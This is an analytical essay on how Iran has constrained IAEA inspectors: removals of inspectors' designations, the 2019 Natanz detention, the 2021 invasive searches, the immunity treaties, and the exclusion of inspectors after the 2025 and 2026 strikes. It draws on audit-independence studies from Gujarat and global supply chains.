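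Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

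Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work in the two groups and still found more truthful reporting under the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing who chose the auditors, who paid them and who might check their work, not from hiring more honest people.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | IAEA in Iran |
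|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The plant | The researchers, at random | The Agency, subject to Iran's veto |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The Agency |
| Can the inspected party drop the inspector? | Yes | No | Yes, at any time |
| Outside check on the work | Very little | Repeat visits for 20% of readings | Laboratory analysis of samples |

Honest reporting depends on an inspector's position as well as character, and this is the Gujarat result that applies best to the IAEA. Iran can withdraw an inspector's designation if it dislikes a report, just as a plant in Gujarat could drop its auditor under the old system. The Gujarat plants also polluted less once they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports, which matters because safeguards are meant to deter states through the risk of early detection.

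The size of the effect in Gujarat does not carry over to the IAEA. Iran does not pay inspectors and can only reject people the Agency proposes. A reputation for leniency brought Gujarat's auditors business from other plants, but an IAEA inspector earns nothing extra for being liked by Iran. Many of the auditors were also skipping measurements altogether, and nothing suggests that IAEA inspectors do that. The Agency already has central pay and some independent checking, two of the changes the trial introduced, so it has less to gain from the rest.

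The trial also cannot show what security of assignment would achieve alone, because the researchers introduced it together with the other changes. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat checks do little if auditors still need to please the plant to be rehired, and randomly assigned auditors still need a fee high enough to pay for the measurements. By that reasoning, a state's power to remove inspectors could weaken the Agency's other protections, but the experiment did not test this.

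### Experience and familiarity in factory audits

A larger study bears on whether experienced inspectors find more. Western companies often pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, with mixed results. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm.

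Audit teams with less experience or less training reported fewer violations, which supports the Agency's view that it cannot simply swap one inspector for another. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn, for example, how to tell that a factory employs children when none are present that day. Noticing a rearranged cascade is a similar skill, because the inspector has to infer what the operator did between visits. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, which fits the findings from Gujarat.

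But teams also reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the same factory before. Short and colleagues had predicted this because people tend to look again where they looked last time and may grow friendly with the managers. This is awkward for the Agency, which valued the removed inspectors partly because they had known Iran's plants for years. Iran could argue that new inspectors would notice things the old ones missed.

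An inspector's familiarity with a site is probably worth more in a centrifuge hall than in a garment factory. A trained inspector can see that a factory's fire exit is locked without having visited before. At Fordow, inspectors had to notice a change from an earlier arrangement, which was easier for someone who had seen that arrangement. New inspectors also help only if they understand cascades, and people with that knowledge were scarce.

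The researchers used existing records and did not assign auditors at random, so experienced teams may have gone to different kinds of factory. They also counted the violations that auditors reported, which may differ from the number that existed. Earlier research they cite on government inspectors found that beginners can be stricter because they follow the rules closely and report every fault, while veterans let minor ones pass.

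The finding about returning auditors is still a good reason to rotate inspectors. The Agency could do this gradually, pairing each newcomer with a veteran and timing the changes so that each specialism stays covered. Iran's letter of September 2023 instead ended several assignments on a single day, and the Agency had no say in which ones. The Agency could also check how experience and familiarity affect its inspectors by comparing how many anomalies new, experienced and returning inspectors record at similar plants. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

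## The 2019 detention at Natanz and physical pressure on inspectors

When Iran removes an inspector, the inspector loses an assignment but can still work elsewhere. At least twice, inspectors in Iran have faced more direct pressure. In October 2019, Iran kept an inspector from leaving the country after an alarm at the Natanz gate. In 2021, Iranian guards searched inspectors, reportedly women, in ways the IAEA called "excessively invasive". The Agency had a clearer legal complaint in both cases than it has about removals, because Iran has agreed by treaty to give inspectors immunity.

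### The alarm at the gate

Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, gave the main Iranian account on 7 November 2019, saying that an inspector had set off an alarm on 28 October during the routine security check at Natanz. The BBC's *Iran cancels accreditation of IAEA nuclear inspector* (2019) quotes him calling the device "a special chemical detector" for explosives that contain nitrates. Guards repeated the test, and Gharibabadi said "the results were the same all the way for only that specific inspector", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA disputes Iran claim that inspector tested positive for explosives* (2019). Press TV's *Iran will not allow security of nuclear facilities to be compromised* (2019) reports him saying that her handbag had also set off the detectors.

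The inspector then went to the toilet while the guards waited for a female employee to search her. When she came back, she no longer tested positive. Iran treated this as suspicious and sent the Agency's member states a memo, which Reuters obtained. According to Middle East Eye's *Iran says atomic inspector 'sneaked out to WC' to hide explosive traces*, Iran wrote that the incident began at about 11 a.m. and that it later found "alarming signals" on the toilet bowl and on parts of the drainage pipes, which it took apart to check. Iran refused the inspector entry and asked the Agency to remove her from the list of designated inspectors, which news reports described as cancelling her accreditation. According to the memo, she left Iran on 30 October.

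The Times of Israel's *In latest escalation, Iran briefly detains international nuclear inspector* (2019) relays a Reuters report, based on three unnamed diplomats, that Iranian officials briefly held the inspector and took her passport and travel documents. Gharibabadi denied both claims.

The Agency confirmed part of the diplomats' account. Cornel Feruta, the IAEA's acting head until Grossi took over that December, told a special meeting of the Board on 7 November that Iran had temporarily prevented an inspector from leaving. SpaceDaily's *Iran's treatment of nuclear inspector 'not acceptable'* (2019), an AFP story, quotes him as calling this "not acceptable", particularly when the Agency had instructed her to leave. The IAEA also said it disagreed with Iran's "characterisation of the situation". It would not give details, so it is unclear whether it rejected the detector readings, the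 story about the toilet or only the suggestion that she had done something wrong.

Nobody disputes that Iran turned the inspector away from Natanz, that she left the country about two days later and that Iran then ended her designation. The main factual dispute is whether Iran held her. Feruta's statement is strong evidence that Iran delayed her departure, because he made it formally to the Board at a meeting where Iran's ambassador could answer him. It does not establish where she was during the delay or how long it lasted. She may have been in a guardroom for an hour or in a hotel without her passport for a day. The diplomats' claim about her documents is unconfirmed.

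Iranian officials also disagreed about why she left. The country's atomic energy organisation said she had decided to abandon her mission and return to Vienna. But Gharibabadi complained that the Agency's "hasty summoning of the inspector" had forced investigators to continue without her, according to TV7 Israel News. His version fits Feruta's statement that the Agency had told her to leave.

Ali Akbar Salehi, who again headed the atomic energy organisation, discussed the case later that month in Press TV's *Iran views IAEA inspector's possession of suspicious material as 'industrial sabotage'* (2019). He said that her answers had not been convincing, that Iran had filmed the events, and that her diplomatic immunity meant Iran could not hold her. He thereby accepted that detaining an inspector would break the rules, so Iran and the Agency disagreed about what had happened, not about the law.

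Most of the evidence that could settle the case has stayed private. Iran does not appear to have published the detector readings, the film or any laboratory results from the toilet and the handbag. Gharibabadi said the Agency had agreed in writing to cooperate with Iran's investigation, but neither side seems to have announced a result. The inspector has not given a public account.

### What a nitrate alarm can show

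Nitrates are common in fertiliser, and some become powerful explosives when mixed with fuel. Airports and other secure sites swab people and objects for traces of them. A guard wipes a cloth over someone's hands or bag and puts the cloth in a machine, which heats it to vaporise any residue. Many of these machines then electrically charge the vapour and measure how long the charged particles take to drift along a tube. Small, compact particles arrive sooner, and the machine compares the arrival times with those of known explosives. Iran has not said whether its detector works this way.

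These machines detect amounts far too small to see, so harmless contact can set them off. Someone may have fertiliser on their shoes, or take nitroglycerin, the explosive in dynamite, for a heart condition. Repeating the test on the same person will probably give the same result, because the residue is still there. The repeated alarms at Natanz therefore make a random fault in the machine less likely, especially if nobody else set it off, but they cannot show whether the source was innocent.

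The negative test after the visit to the toilet does not help much either. Washing removes fertiliser and medicine as well as explosives, and people waiting for a long security check often need the toilet. The signals from the toilet bowl are also hard to interpret because urine normally contains some nitrate from food, so the investigators would have needed readings from other toilets for comparison. The missing laboratory results matter so much because a laboratory could have identified the exact compound in the samples.

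Iran had good reason to keep a visitor out until someone could explain an explosives alarm. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had hit Natanz about a decade earlier, and assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Salehi called the incident "industrial sabotage" and compared it to Stuxnet, but the published evidence falls far short of supporting this. There is also no public evidence that guards staged the alarm to harass the inspector.

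### The immunity of inspectors

Iran has promised immunity to inspectors in two treaties. Article 10 of its safeguards agreement requires it to give them the protections set out in the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), a treaty open to all the Agency's members. Iran also joined that treaty itself. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* date its acceptance to 21 May 1974, six days after the safeguards agreement took effect. An April 2025 IAEA list of states' reservations to the treaty, also titled *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, has no entry for Iran.

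The immunities agreement protects all Agency staff from legal action over their official work. It gives inspectors further protection during inspections and on the journeys there and back:

- Immunity from "personal arrest or detention"
- Immunity from "seizure of their personal baggage"
- Inviolability of their papers and documents
- The same treatment of their baggage as diplomats of similar rank receive

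These extra protections apply "so far as is necessary for the effective exercise" of an inspector's functions, which gives a state some room to dispute individual cases. But it is hard to see how an inspector could work effectively if the state she was inspecting could stop her from going home. The agreement does not define detention, so Iran could say that someone free to move around the country is not detained. Iran's position would be much weaker if officials also took her passport, as the diplomats said, because that would conflict with the protection of her papers too.

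Gharibabadi insisted that Iran had not violated the inspector's immunity, but according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, he also said that the investigators had seized her handbag. Taken literally, the agreement forbids this. Iran might reply that the investigators kept the bag only long enough to test it, which would be closer to a search than a seizure.

Immunity does not exempt inspectors from security checks. The agreement requires the Agency to help states "secure the observance of police regulations", and Article 87 of the safeguards agreement requires inspectors to work in a way that does not affect a plant's safety. A swab test at the gate is compatible with both. The comparison with diplomats suggests a stricter standard for searching baggage. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, officials may inspect a diplomat's personal baggage only if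 they have serious grounds to suspect it contains prohibited items, and the diplomat or a representative must be present. Several alarms for explosives might well count as serious grounds.

A state that suspects an inspector of a crime also has lawful ways to pursue the case. It can ask the Agency to waive the inspector's immunity, and the Agency must do so if the immunity would impede justice and the waiver would not harm the Agency's interests. The state can also demand consultations over an abuse of immunity. In the meantime, it can keep the inspector out of the plant and withdraw the designation. Iran could therefore have protected Natanz without delaying the inspector's departure, even if every detector reading was correct.

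Either Iran or the Agency could have sought a ruling from the International Court of Justice. Under the immunities agreement, if the Agency and a state disagree about the agreement and cannot agree on another way to settle the dispute, the court is to be asked for an advisory opinion, which both must accept as decisive. China and several other states excluded this provision when they joined, but Iran did not. The Agency does not appear to have used it over the 2019 incident or the later searches.

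### The searches of 2021

In April 2021 an explosion and power cut damaged centrifuges in the main underground plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, tightened security and restricted inspectors' access to the plant until July. In June the IAEA told Iran that inspectors had experienced "excessively invasive physical searches" on several occasions since April. Iran said it would review its new security procedures. On 30 August the IAEA wrote again that the searches had continued and that inspectors felt intimidated. It warned that Grossi would have to tell the Board if Iran did not act at once.

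The dispute became public on 14 September, when Norman (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal that guards had physically harassed several female inspectors at Natanz since June. One diplomat counted at least four incidents and another five to seven. Dawn reported that the allegations included inappropriate touching and orders to remove clothing. The Agency's formal reports confirm the invasive searches but not these details, and they do not name Natanz or mention the inspectors' sex. The more serious allegations therefore rest on accounts from anonymous diplomats.

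The IAEA responded to the newspaper report by calling the incidents "unacceptable". It said that Iran had explained its reinforced security and that there had been "no further incidents" since the two sides discussed the matter. But the United States said in a position paper that week that harassment was continuing, according to *IAEA calls Iran's treatment of inspectors 'unacceptable'* (2021), a Reuters story carried by The National. On 25 October the Agency itself wrote to Iran that inspectors had continued to experience invasive searches. The searches may have stopped after the August letter and then resumed, or the Agency may have been too quick to declare the problem solved.

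Iran did not deny searching inspectors. Gharibabadi wrote on Twitter that Iran had "reasonably" tightened security and that inspectors had gradually adapted to the new rules. In a letter of 8 November, Iran asked the Agency to advise its inspectors to comply and to report specifically "any evidence of probable misconduct". It also said there was no legal basis for taking the matter to the Board.

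The request for specific evidence is partly fair, since Iran could not discipline a guard without knowing what had happened and when. But an inspector who made a specific complaint would risk losing her designation.

The Agency replied on 16 November that several of Iran's procedures conflicted with inspectors' immunities and kept them from working effectively, and that some also departed from accepted security practice at nuclear plants. Grossi reported the matter to the Board the next day. Neither the procedures nor the Agency's detailed objections are public, so outsiders cannot judge which procedures were excessive.

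Iran gave its fullest legal answer on 1 December in a note that appears in Spanish as the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 1 de diciembre de 2021* (2021). Iran said that saboteurs had attacked its nuclear sites three times in two years and damaged some of the Agency's monitoring equipment. It argued that the security of nuclear plants is a matter for the state and "not subject to any agreement with the Agency". It also said that checks before an inspection could not impede the inspection.

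The attacks are a strong argument for careful screening, but Iran's legal claims are weaker. Iran's agreement with the Agency limits how it may treat inspectors, and a state generally cannot excuse a treaty breach by citing its own security rules. Iran relied on the Agency's duty to cooperate with national authorities, but that duty does not cancel the inspectors' immunities. It also makes little difference that a search takes place before the inspection, because an inspector has to pass through the gate to reach the cascades, and Iran could use an intimidating search to discourage her from coming back.

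Iran also pointed out that the Agency's deputy head had gone through the same procedure at Natanz and seen that guards applied it properly. This shows that guards could carry out the procedure acceptably, but it is weak evidence of how they treated more junior staff. They had good reason to behave well with a senior official who could complain directly to Grossi.

France, Germany and Britain supported the inspectors at the Board on 25 November. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2021), they called the searches "unacceptable and unprecedented" and asked Grossi to report any new incident promptly. By 5 March 2022 the IAEA had reported that Iranian security staff had not acted inappropriately since its previous report in November, but Iran still had not answered the letter of 16 November about its procedures. The three governments noted the improvement but still asked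 for a written reply, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2022).

The guards' conduct had therefore improved before Iran and the Agency settled what the rules allowed. The improvement followed Grossi's report to the Board, which suggests that exposing their conduct helped. But relations had also improved, since Grossi and Eslami had agreed in December to work on their other disputes, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Without an agreed change to the procedures, Iran could resume the earlier searches at any time.

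### Detention and searches compared with removal

Iran can remove an inspector without giving any reason, but it needs an explanation for detaining one or carrying out an intrusive search. It cited the alarm to explain the 2019 detention and the sabotage at Natanz to explain the 2021 searches. Either explanation may have been sincere. Other states can ask for the laboratory results or compare the search procedure with normal practice elsewhere, but they have nothing comparable to check when Iran withdraws a designation by letter.

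Detention also violates a specific rule, which makes it easier for the Agency to object. Feruta could tell the Board that Iran's conduct was unacceptable without having to show that it had impaired inspections, but Grossi could not do so over Iran's 2023 withdrawal of inspector designations.

The Board met ten days after the incident at Natanz, and the US ambassador called the meeting "unprecedented" (Wolcott, 2019, *IAEA Board of Governors*). By contrast, after Iran withdrew inspectors' designations in September 2023, the Board took nearly nine months to formally call on it to reverse the withdrawals. The comparison is imperfect because the 2019 meeting also dealt with unexplained uranium particles at an undeclared site. But a Western official told Reuters that the Agency had put the inspector's case on the agenda to show how seriously it took a "potentially damaging precedent".

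In 2019 Iran detained the inspector and ended her designation. The detention, which delayed her departure by two days at most, drew criticism, but her removal, a lasting loss to the Agency, went almost unchallenged. Feruta publicly objected to Iran preventing her from leaving, but not to the end of her designation. The European Union said it was "deeply concerned" but understood that the incident "was resolved", according to Middle East Eye. By then she was safely out of Iran but could no longer inspect there.

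The immunities agreement has a similar gap. It forbids a state to make Agency officials leave the country because of their official work. Even for misconduct outside that work, the state's foreign minister must consult the Director General before approving an order to leave. But a state can stop an inspector's work without such an order by withdrawing the inspector's designation under the safeguards agreement, which requires neither the minister's approval nor consultation and leaves the inspector with no reason to stay.

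Removing inspectors is therefore usually the better way for a government to weaken monitoring with little political damage, and the effects last longer. The inspector held in 2019 got home within days, and the invasive searches had stopped by early 2022, at least for a time, but Iran refused repeated requests to restore the inspectors it removed in 2023.

Detention and searches can still do damage that removal from the list cannot, because they frighten the inspectors who remain on it. An inspector who fears being held or mistreated may hurry through a visit or decline to travel, and managers in Vienna may hesitate to send anyone. If guards single out women, the Agency may also face pressure to send only men, which would shrink an already small pool of specialists. A European official told Reuters in 2019 that there was "a real concern" about how the incident would affect future inspections.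 There is no public evidence that inspectors refused assignments afterwards, but a state can make the risk credible by detaining only a few people. Threats from Iran after June 2025 would raise the same fear.

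## Threats, the 2025 law and the exclusion of inspectors

Until June 2025, Iran pressured inspectors individually or in groups, while their colleagues kept visiting the enrichment plants. Inspectors were inside Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June, according to a September 2025 IAEA report. They have not entered an enrichment plant since. Israeli and American bombing interrupted their work, and Iran then passed a law that gave it control over their return.

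### The withdrawal and the law of 2 July

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the Agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an inspection on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that day, and the Agency cancelled the visit. The Agency then stopped all inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors from Iran.

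The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* says that Iran "expelled" inspectors on 4 July, but the IAEA described the withdrawal as its own decision, necessary given the security situation. Iran is responsible instead for what happened when the Agency later wanted to return.

Iran's parliament passed a bill suspending cooperation on 25 June, the day after the fighting ended, with 221 votes in favour. The Guardian Council, which vets legislation, approved it the next day. Shafaq News' *Iran approves law to halt IAEA cooperation* (2025) quotes the council's spokesman as saying the suspension would last until Iran had full guarantees of its sovereignty and territorial integrity and of the security of its nuclear scientists and sites. President Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July. The United States called it "unacceptable".

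The law requires the Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspection, according to Reuters' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). The president chairs this council of senior ministers and military commanders, and the supreme leader must confirm its decisions. Accounts of the law's other provisions differ. The Stimson Center lists bans on new cameras, inspector access and reporting, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* found no concrete measures in the text. In practice the council decided on any cooperation, as Iran told the Agency in November 2025.

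The 1974 agreement already gave Iran a veto over each inspector, and the law added a veto over each visit. On 14 August Iran asked the Agency to accept this in a draft "new Arrangement", under which the Agency would submit requests to inspect undamaged plants "on a case by case basis". Grossi replied the next day that the Agency would keep giving advance notice, as the safeguards agreement provides. A state can turn down a request, but notice obliges it to prepare for a visit. He added that Iran could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". Iran's new law could not excuse a breach of the treaty, just as its security rules could not in 2021.

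### Accusations and threats

Iranian politicians accused the Agency of helping to prepare the attack. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, called the Agency "an enabler of war and aggression", according to Jago News. Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025) reports Iran's argument that the Agency had provided a justification for the strikes, which began the day after the Board's vote. The vote may well have helped Israel defend the attack in public. But Israel could hardly have planned an air campaign in a day, and Grossi had written the report behind the vote because the Board had asked him for it seven months earlier.

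In late June the hardline newspaper Kayhan claimed that documents showed Grossi was an Israeli spy, and called for his trial and execution if he came to Iran. In July Mahmoud Nabavian, a member of parliament, claimed that Iran had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes. Neither gave evidence that outsiders could check. Ali Larijani, an adviser to the supreme leader, had warned during the war that Iran would deal with Grossi once it was over. In August Larijani became secretary of the council that approves inspections.

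The government took a milder line. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Amir Saeid Iravani, told CBS on 29 June that Grossi and his inspectors faced no threat. The next day the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, asked how anyone could expect Iran to guarantee inspectors' safety days after the bombing. He was referring to the danger from further strikes, but his answer would not have reassured inspectors, whom a member of parliament soon accused of spying.

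The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the demands for Grossi's execution unacceptable. France, Germany and Britain condemned the threats in a joint statement on 30 June, and Argentina, Grossi's home country, also condemned them. That summer the Wall Street Journal reported that Austria had given him a police guard because of a threat from Iran. The Agency confirmed that he had a guard but did not confirm where the threat came from.

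Iran also made a complaint about inspectors that the Agency partly accepted. After an inspection at Fordow on 14 May 2025, inspectors took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna, when they should have returned them to the Agency's workplace at the site. The questionnaire is the document in which an operator describes a plant to the Agency. The Agency gave the pages back on 26 May and expressed regret. On 14 August Iran withdrew the designations of the two inspectors involved. The Agency called this unjustified because the pages, though they described part of the plant's interior, contained nothing that compromised its security.

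Iran had a better reason for removing these two inspectors than it gave in September 2023, when it removed inspectors over their governments' statements. The two had mishandled a sensitive document, and the United States bombed Fordow less than six weeks later. But there is no evidence that the document helped the bombers, and Iran did not object until August. By then, removing two people had little practical effect. In early September, 122 inspectors were still designated, and since the war they had been able to inspect only the Bushehr power plant.

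### The Cairo agreement and access to undamaged sites

Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel, on 27 August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections elsewhere. Iran promised to report on the bombed plants and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", and the Agency would give notice of visits to undamaged plants as before. But Grossi also said Iran would follow its "recently adopted internal procedures", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. Both sides could therefore keep their positions, since the Agency would send notices and the Supreme National Security Council would decide how to respond.

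According to the IAEA report of 12 November 2025, the Agency gave notice on 10 and 11 September of inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, and Iran at first allowed only one, at the Tehran research reactor. After the Agency complained in October, Iran opened three more facilities in Tehran. Iran still had not sent the promised report on the bombed plants.

By then the political basis for the Cairo agreement was weakening. UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September, after Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium, including its location. The same day, Iran stated in writing that the agreement was "terminated".

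Inspections continued for a while. The IAEA report of 27 February 2026 shows that Iran had by then let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once except the Karun power plant, which is in the early stages of construction and has no nuclear material. Inspectors also visited a small location in Tehran where Iran uses nuclear material outside its main facilities.

| Declared facilities | Number | First inspection after the June 2025 strikes |
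|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant units | 3 | From late August 2025 |
| Research reactor and laboratories in Tehran | 4 | September to early November 2025 |
| Undamaged reactor facilities at Isfahan | 4 | Between 12 November 2025 and 29 January 2026 |
| Karaj waste store | 1 | 15 February 2026 |
| Karun power plant | 1 | None |
| Plants damaged in June 2025 | 8 | None |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | None |

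The Agency did not name the four facilities at Isfahan, but they are the only ones left once the others are accounted for.

Several published accounts understate the access Iran gave inspectors. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank critical of Iran, says that Iran permitted verification at only one undamaged site besides Bushehr, which was true in September 2025 but not by November. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that Bushehr was the only facility inspected since "last June", which is correct only for the period after the second war began. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the Agency reported in November 2025 that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement. Iran had sent nothing about the bombed plants, but the Agency acknowledged in that report that Iran had begun to admit inspectors to undamaged ones.

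Iran could therefore say, accurately, that it had opened 12 of its 13 undamaged facilities, but none of the 12 enriches uranium. The total was misleading, as the long list of designated inspectors had been in 2023.

### The second war and its aftermath

In early February 2026 the Agency made another request to Iran, asking to check the contents of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance. Iran answered that normal safeguards were "untenable" in the circumstances. Grossi attended talks between Iran and the United States on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were to follow in Vienna the next week.

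The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the Agency again stopped inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors returned only to Bushehr, on 1–3 June.

The memorandum that Iran and the United States signed that month briefly raised hopes of wider access. Grossi said on 24 June that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said this could happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Two days earlier, Baghaei had denied that Iran had made any new commitments on inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026). No inspections took place over the summer, and the EU complained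 about this to the Board in September.

On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The Express Tribune (2026) gives the result as 23 in favour, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstentions. Iran rejected the decision as political and unlawful but let inspectors into Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September.

That was the most recent inspection the Agency had reported by its Board meeting in November 2026. In its report that month, the Agency urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Baghaei responded that cooperation would not improve unless the situation changed (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States,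 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Neither side appears to have announced any wider access by early December.

### Iran's case for keeping inspectors out

Two states bombed Iran's enrichment plants even though Iran had IAEA inspectors in them. The IAEA's General Conference, which includes all its member states, has resolved that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the Agency's own Statute. Grossi cited those resolutions to the Board on the first day of the war and has often said that nuclear sites must never be attacked, but he has not gone as far as Iran wants. Baghaei complained in November 2026 that the Agency acknowledged the disruption to inspections but would not name "military aggression" as the principal cause.

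Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, made the same point more sharply in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), saying that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. The timing of both wars gives his argument some support. Israel attacked on the day inspectors were due at the new Isfahan plant, and the second war began two days after a round of talks that Grossi had attended. Iran therefore has reason to doubt that cooperating with inspectors protects it from attack.

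Iran also fears what inspectors would reveal. In a letter described in the Agency's November 2026 report, it objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the Agency to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what it learned. Iran also cited the US president's repeated public threats to attack its nuclear sites again, the Associated Press reported. Inspectors have a duty of confidentiality, but a reward that large would tempt some people in any organisation. It would also tempt Iran's own nuclear staff, and keeping inspectors out does not stop them from passing on information.

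Official reporting is a more serious difficulty than a corrupt inspector. An inspector who confirmed that uranium had survived in a particular tunnel would show a future attacker where to aim. The Board has asked Grossi to include the locations of Iran's uranium in reports to its members and to the Security Council. The United States receives both sets of reports. Grossi described the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels in a report dated 27 February 2026, the day before the second war began. He relied on commercial satellite pictures, so he probably told the United States nothing new, whereas an inspector inside the tunnels could have reported much more. There is no evidence that the report influenced the choice of targets.

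The Agency replies that these dangers do not cancel Iran's obligations. Grossi wrote to Iran on 3 February 2026 that its duty to cooperate "could not be made conditional upon the elimination of perceived threats". The Cairo agreement was an attempt at the kind of arrangement that the 1974 agreement requires when unusual circumstances limit access. Iran ended it over a Board resolution rather than a new attack. Iran could leave the non-proliferation treaty, which lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but Baghaei says Iran remains in the treaty and committed to its obligations.

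Iran reported several attacks on Bushehr in March and April 2026, yet inspectors were working there by June. This shows that Iran can receive inspectors safely when it chooses to, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that normal safeguards are "materially impracticable". FDD attributes the access to pressure from Russia. The fuel at Bushehr is also far less sensitive than the material Iran held at Isfahan.

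The claim is more plausible for the bombed plants. Araghchi said in July 2025 that entering them posed safety and security risks, and the ruined buildings may well contain unexploded bombs or leaking UF6. But the four governments told the Board in September 2026 that the Agency sees no current technical reason to stay away. Iran could also report what it believes is in the ruins without anyone entering them. The safeguards agreement requires Iran to send the Agency that report, but Iran had not done so by November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes.

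Iran's security concerns are therefore a good reason for delay, safety precautions and strict limits on who learns where the uranium is, but a much weaker reason for refusing access indefinitely and sending no report, particularly since Iran will cooperate only once threats that only Washington can withdraw have ended.

### Open exclusion and selective removal

After Iran removed specialists from the inspector list in 2023, the Agency argued about how well the remaining inspectors could detect undeclared changes. Inspectors have not visited the enrichment plants since June 2025, so they are certain to miss any such change inside, however experienced they are. Satellites can detect some activity outside, but they cannot count cylinders in a tunnel.

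The loss is also much easier to demonstrate. The Agency can name each plant closed to inspectors and the date of its last visit. By mid-November 2026 it had missed about 17 monthly checks on Iran's highly enriched uranium. For 2024, when specialists were missing but inspections continued, it still concluded that Iran's declared material had remained in peaceful use. In November 2026 it reported that it could no longer draw that conclusion.

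The Board responded more strongly to the exclusion of inspectors than to the removals in 2023. Its call for the return of the inspectors removed that year came late, in a resolution mostly about other matters. After the exclusion, it passed resolutions in November 2025 and June 2026 that centred on access and on Iran's missing uranium records, then reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

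The last of these steps, the Board's report, was not formally a response to the exclusion of inspectors. It completed a procedure that began on 12 June 2025, when inspectors were still in the plants and the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. In a statement published by the UK government, the sponsors said the Board had delayed the report to give Iran time to change course. Fifteen months of refused access probably helped to end the Board's patience.

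Excluding inspectors is more visible than selectively removing them, but so far it has been no easier to reverse, and the reaction has not reopened any plant. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an AFP story about a Security Council meeting in October, notes that many saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

Removing specialists and openly refusing inspections suit different situations. In 2023 Iran still had something to lose from closing its plants to inspectors, including quiet understandings with Washington and the Agency's yearly assurance about its declared uranium. Removing specialists let it retaliate without giving those up. By late 2025 Iran had already been bombed and UN sanctions had returned, so open refusal put less at risk. It may also have seen an advantage in keeping its enemies unsure what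 had survived, though that uncertainty could give them a reason to strike again.

### Whether one led to the other

Iran first removed a few inspectors and later shut out nearly all of them. This sequence is consistent with an escalation in which Iran tested the Agency, met little resistance and then went further, but there is little evidence that the first step led to the second.

Iran agreed to more frequent inspections at Fordow in December 2024, and on 12 June 2025 it agreed to let inspectors into the new Isfahan plant the next day, so access to the enrichment plants was not shrinking steadily before the war. If Israel had not attacked, a weakened team of inspectors would probably have kept visiting. After the attack, the Agency itself withdrew the inspectors from Iran. Iran justified the 2025 law by citing the strikes and the Agency's failure to condemn them, and no published Iranian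 document presents the law as a continuation of the 2023 removals.

Iran's withdrawal of the two inspectors' designations in August 2025 comes closest to connecting its old power to reject individual inspectors with its new power to exclude inspectors under the 2025 law. Iran was using both powers at the time, and its objection to the two inspectors arrived on the same day as its proposal for case-by-case visits. But the mistake at Fordow happened before the war, and Iran might have withdrawn their designations over it anyway.

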